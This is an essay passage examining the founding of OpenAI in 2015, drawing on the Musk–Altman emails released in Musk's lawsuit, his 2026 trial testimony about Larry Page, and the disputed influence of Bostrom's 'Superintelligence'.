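Most of what outsiders know about the following months comes from emails that both sides released during the lawsuit Musk filed against OpenAI in 2024.

On the evening of 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and thought many of the top 50 or so people in the field would join. He proposed that the technology belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit, with staff paid as they would be at a successful startup. Musk replied two hours later, "Probably worth a conversation." Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces both messages, and neither man mentions Bostrom in them.

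This is the earliest known proposal for the laboratory, and it came from Altman. Isaacson, however, says that Musk approached Altman. He writes that Musk met President Obama in May 2015, urged him to regulate AI, decided that Obama understood the risk but wouldn't act, and "then turned to" Altman. Musk and Altman may well have talked before the email. Isaacson writes that Musk had been hosting dinners about how to counter Google and promote AI safety. If Altman knew of them, he also knew that a remark about Google would appeal to Musk. Altman could also have mentioned Bostrom's book, which both men had praised in public. He may have thought Google was the better argument, or seen no need to mention a book they both knew.

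On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan. The laboratory would "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment", with safety as "a first-class requirement". It would start with seven to ten people in a spare Y Combinator building. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz would sit on a board that decided how to use the technology for the good of the world. Altman also suggested holding back a letter calling for regulation until the project was under way. Musk replied, "Agree on all." Neither man mentioned Bostrom or Google in the exchange.

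Hayden Field summarises the later messages about money in The Verge's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. In October Altman suggested a $100 million commitment and a "Safety Board", beginning with himself and Musk, that would have to approve the release of anything dangerous. Musk wanted to discuss governance first, because he didn't want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. He had hesitated over FLI's programme for a similar reason ten months earlier.

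In November Musk proposed calling the laboratory "Freemind", to suggest "the opposite of Deepmind's one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He also explained why he would give it his time as well as his money, even if that hurt SpaceX and Tesla somewhat. He wrote that if he really believed AI was "potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, then action should follow belief". In the same email he objected to DeepMind by name. He had described the threat from AI in almost the same words at MIT a year before. The email is the best evidence that fear of AI was one of his reasons for founding OpenAI, because he wrote it privately, to a man who had already agreed to take part, before the two had anything to quarrel over.

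On 22 November Musk told cofounder Greg Brockman that $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion, and promised to cover whatever others didn't give. According to OpenAI, the nonprofit eventually raised less than $45 million from him. On 11 December, launch day, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone OpenAI had hired. Musk congratulated the new staff that afternoon and told them they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

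Of these documents, only Altman's blog post mentions Bostrom. The May proposal, the "Freemind" email, the email about the $1 billion and the launch-day messages mention Google or DeepMind. The June plan and the drafts of the public announcement mention neither company, though Musk wrote in his draft that the power of digital intelligence should not be "overly concentrated".

The emails don't mention Bostrom, which is weak evidence against the popular story. The lawyers chose these emails for a dispute over money, control and OpenAI's nonprofit status, so they had little reason to look for mentions of a book. The emails also don't record what was said on phone calls and at dinners. Field's list of exhibits doesn't mention "Superintelligence" either, but she summarizes the exhibits and could easily have left out a passing reference.

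### What the founders said OpenAI was for

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) quotes an interview that Musk and Altman gave the journalist Steven Levy at the launch. Asked how OpenAI came about, Musk said there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and added, "We think probably many is good." Altman said that AI should empower individuals and that OpenAI should make it freely available. The following April, in a reply his staff had requested for a New York Times reporter, Musk wrote that they had founded OpenAI to spread the power of AI widely and prevent a single company or individual from holding it.

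The case for spreading AI widely is hard to derive from Bostrom. It addresses the problem of one company having too much power, but Bostrom's main worry was a machine that no company could control, and making more such machines doesn't obviously help. Brockman argued in 2016 that many AI systems of about equal ability could keep any one bad actor in check. His argument depends on no system getting far ahead of the others, which is closer to Robin Hanson's view of how AI will develop than to Bostrom's.

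On 2 January 2016 Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, raised this objection in an email to Musk, saying that releasing AI openly could be very dangerous, and sent him the essay from Slate Star Codex. Sutskever summarised the essay for the others as arguing that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything helps someone unscrupulous with enough hardware to build the unsafe one first. Sutskever didn't dispute this, but replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that for the time being sharing its science helped with recruitment, to which Musk answered "Yup."

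So the founders understood arguments like Bostrom's and, at least in private, were willing to change their plans because of them. But the reason they gave publicly for founding OpenAI was about who would control AI, which Musk had fought Google over since 2013.

Brockman and Sutskever later questioned how far Musk's objection to concentrated power went. In September 2017, while negotiating with him over turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, they wrote to him that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his concern that Hassabis might create one, but feared that the structure Musk wanted would let Musk become a dictator. OpenAI (2024) reports that he had demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. Musk had told them that he didn't want to control the final AGI. His behaviour in 2017 can't establish what he wanted in 2015, but it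 fits Mallaby's suggestion that rivalry motivated him as well as fear.

### The quarrel with Larry Page

In April 2026 Musk gave a jury in Oakland, California, a much simpler explanation. He testified that he had asked Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page had said this would be fine as long as AI survived. When Musk called that insane, Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" Musk said, according to Emirates 24/7's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial*. Fortune (2026) reported that he also invoked "Terminator", as he had on CNBC 12 years earlier. He is not known to have mentioned Bostrom's book in his testimony.

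The story Musk told at the trial predates his lawsuit. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) calls it "oft-told", and both Isaacson and Metz and colleagues had published versions of it in 2023. But Musk was hardly a neutral witness. He was accusing OpenAI of betraying its original charitable mission, and it helped him to describe that mission as a defence of humanity against Google. He also owned a competitor, xAI, which he launched in 2023 and admitted in court was run for profit. PBS reported that OpenAI's lawyers argued he was suing to help xAI. The verdict in May 2026 was based on Musk having filed the suit too late, so it didn't settle why anyone founded OpenAI.

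Musk later gave the same general account. In July 2026 he told the editor of The Economist that he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's near-total control of AI, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He added that the plan had instead sped up the race he had hoped to slow down.

Accounts disagree about when the quarrel happened, which weakens the claim that a single insult caused OpenAI. Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. Metz and colleagues place it at his 44th birthday party in July 2015, at a Napa Valley resort, where some of the more than 30 guests gathered to listen. Their account is better supported because they interviewed two people who were there. They also report that Musk later called the insult "the last straw".

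If Musk and Page quarreled in July 2015, it was after Altman had proposed the laboratory and Musk had replied "Agree on all". The quarrel may have made Musk more determined, but it can't have given him or Altman the idea. If they quarreled in 2013, it could have given Musk the idea, but he then waited about two years to act on it. The earlier date would also weaken the popular story about the book, since Musk would have been arguing that AI might make humanity extinct months before "Superintelligence" came out. Musk and Page may have had the argument more than once, since Musk kept returning to the subject.

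Musk's testimony also conflicts with the Times on when the friendship ended. The Times reported that he and Page stopped speaking soon after the party. Musk told the jury that after he recruited Sutskever from Google, Page refused to speak to him ever again, and Sutskever didn't give his final word until the day of the launch. By this account, the founding of OpenAI ended the friendship, though the insult may have been one of Musk's reasons for founding it.

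The date of the party doesn't affect the broader claim that Musk wanted a counterweight to Google because he didn't trust Page with AI. He had tried to keep Page from getting control of DeepMind at the end of 2013, and Google or DeepMind comes up repeatedly in the emails. The insult is probably a memorable example of a disagreement that had lasted for years.

### The dinner, the safety board and Puerto Rico

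A few weeks after the 2015 party, according to the Times, Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers at the Rosewood hotel in Silicon Valley. Isaacson writes that Musk and Altman decided to found a nonprofit laboratory at a small dinner in Palo Alto, presumably the same one. They also discussed whether a few AI systems controlled by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones, and decided that many would be safer. Musk later said they had wanted "something like a Linux version of AI", referring to the free operating system that no company owns. But the two had been discussing the laboratory for at least a month before the dinner and had already agreed on its outline, so the dinner probably did more to win over researchers than to produce the idea.

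When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they insisted on an independent safety board of technologists and ethicists, and Musk was a member. The board first met at SpaceX, and Page, Hassabis, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and the investor Reid Hoffman were among those present. Isaacson writes that the board never met again and that Musk thought it worthless. He describes the board before Musk's dinners and meeting with Obama, implying that Musk started looking for other ways to restrain Google because the board had failed.

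Metz and colleagues date the meeting to 14 August 2015, seven weeks after "Agree on all". They give an exact day and cite three people familiar with the meeting, so their date is more reliable than the order of events in Isaacson's account. Mallaby writes that Musk used what he heard there to help set up OpenAI. That is possible, because he and Altman hadn't yet settled OpenAI's funding, name or structure. But Musk was already planning a rival to DeepMind when he met its board, so the meeting can't be why he started. If anything, Hassabis and Page had more reason to feel deceived by Musk than he had to feel let down by them.

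No known participant account or document from the time describes anyone proposing the laboratory at FLI's Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, where another version of the story places OpenAI's origin. Altman isn't on the list of participants. His May email also reads like a new suggestion, and Musk's reply, "Probably worth a conversation", would be odd if he had been planning the same thing since January. According to Field, Musk and Altman did agree to meet in Puerto Rico in December 2018, which could have added to the confusion. The conference may have helped indirectly by introducing Musk to researchers who took the danger seriously.

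### The best case for the book

The case that Bostrom influenced OpenAI is stronger if it rests on Altman rather than Musk. There is good evidence that Musk was afraid of AI before the book, but the documents from the founding contain no similar evidence about Altman. Altman praised "Superintelligence" in February 2015, repeated much of its argument, and proposed the laboratory three months later. If the book made him afraid of AI, or made his fear urgent, it helped cause OpenAI even if it had no effect on Musk.

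This would also explain how a warning about superintelligent machines could lead people to try to build one. If nobody can correct such a machine once it exists, a great deal depends on who builds the first one. A reader who accepts this and also believes, as Altman wrote in May, that nobody can stop AI may conclude that the safest course is to build it first. Altman planned to work on the control problem while building the machine, rather than solve it first as Bostrom advised, and to do so in a laboratory he trusted more than Google.

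The book may also have helped OpenAI recruit. OpenAI needed researchers who would turn down better offers from DeepMind and Google for the sake of a mission, and it was easier to be taken seriously when talking about that mission after "Superintelligence" and the open letter from Puerto Rico. On launch day Altman told Musk that the new staff felt they had "do the right thing" on their side. But no founding researcher is known to have cited the book as a reason for joining, and the open letter probably did more to make AI safety respectable among researchers, since their own colleagues had written it.

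This case is weakest in linking Altman's fear to his proposal. In the May email he gave Google's lead as the reason to act, and he may have wanted to run an ambitious AI project anyway, since he had been interested in AI since he was a student. He is not known to have said what he thought about AI's dangers before he read Bostrom, or whether he would have written to Musk without the book.

### Whether something like OpenAI would have existed anyway

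One writer on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, estimated that ideas like Bostrom's made OpenAI over 50% more likely. A critic replied in 2026 that a rival to DeepMind would have arisen anyway.

The two claims conflict less than they seem to. If the estimate means a relative increase, and the chance of OpenAI existing without those ideas was 40%, then the ideas raised it to somewhat over 60%. OpenAI might well have existed without them. The estimate also covers a whole body of thought, including Yudkowsky's work and whatever Hassabis told Musk in 2012, so the share due to *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, must be smaller.

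The critic has good evidence that companies already valued AI enough to compete for researchers before Bostrom's book. Metz and colleagues describe a 2012 auction in which Google, Microsoft and the Chinese company Baidu bid for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his graduate students. Google won with a bid of $44 million. Facebook then tried and failed to buy DeepMind, and built up its own research laboratory instead.

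But a rival to DeepMind could have been quite different from OpenAI. In 2015 the existing rivals were parts of large companies, and few people outside DeepMind said openly that they were trying to build AGI. A nonprofit with that aim needed someone to propose it, a donor willing to promise up to $1 billion, and researchers willing to accept less money than they could get elsewhere. Musk already had reasons to be that donor before he heard of "Superintelligence". Altman's decision to propose the nonprofit is the part of the plan most likely to have depended on the book.
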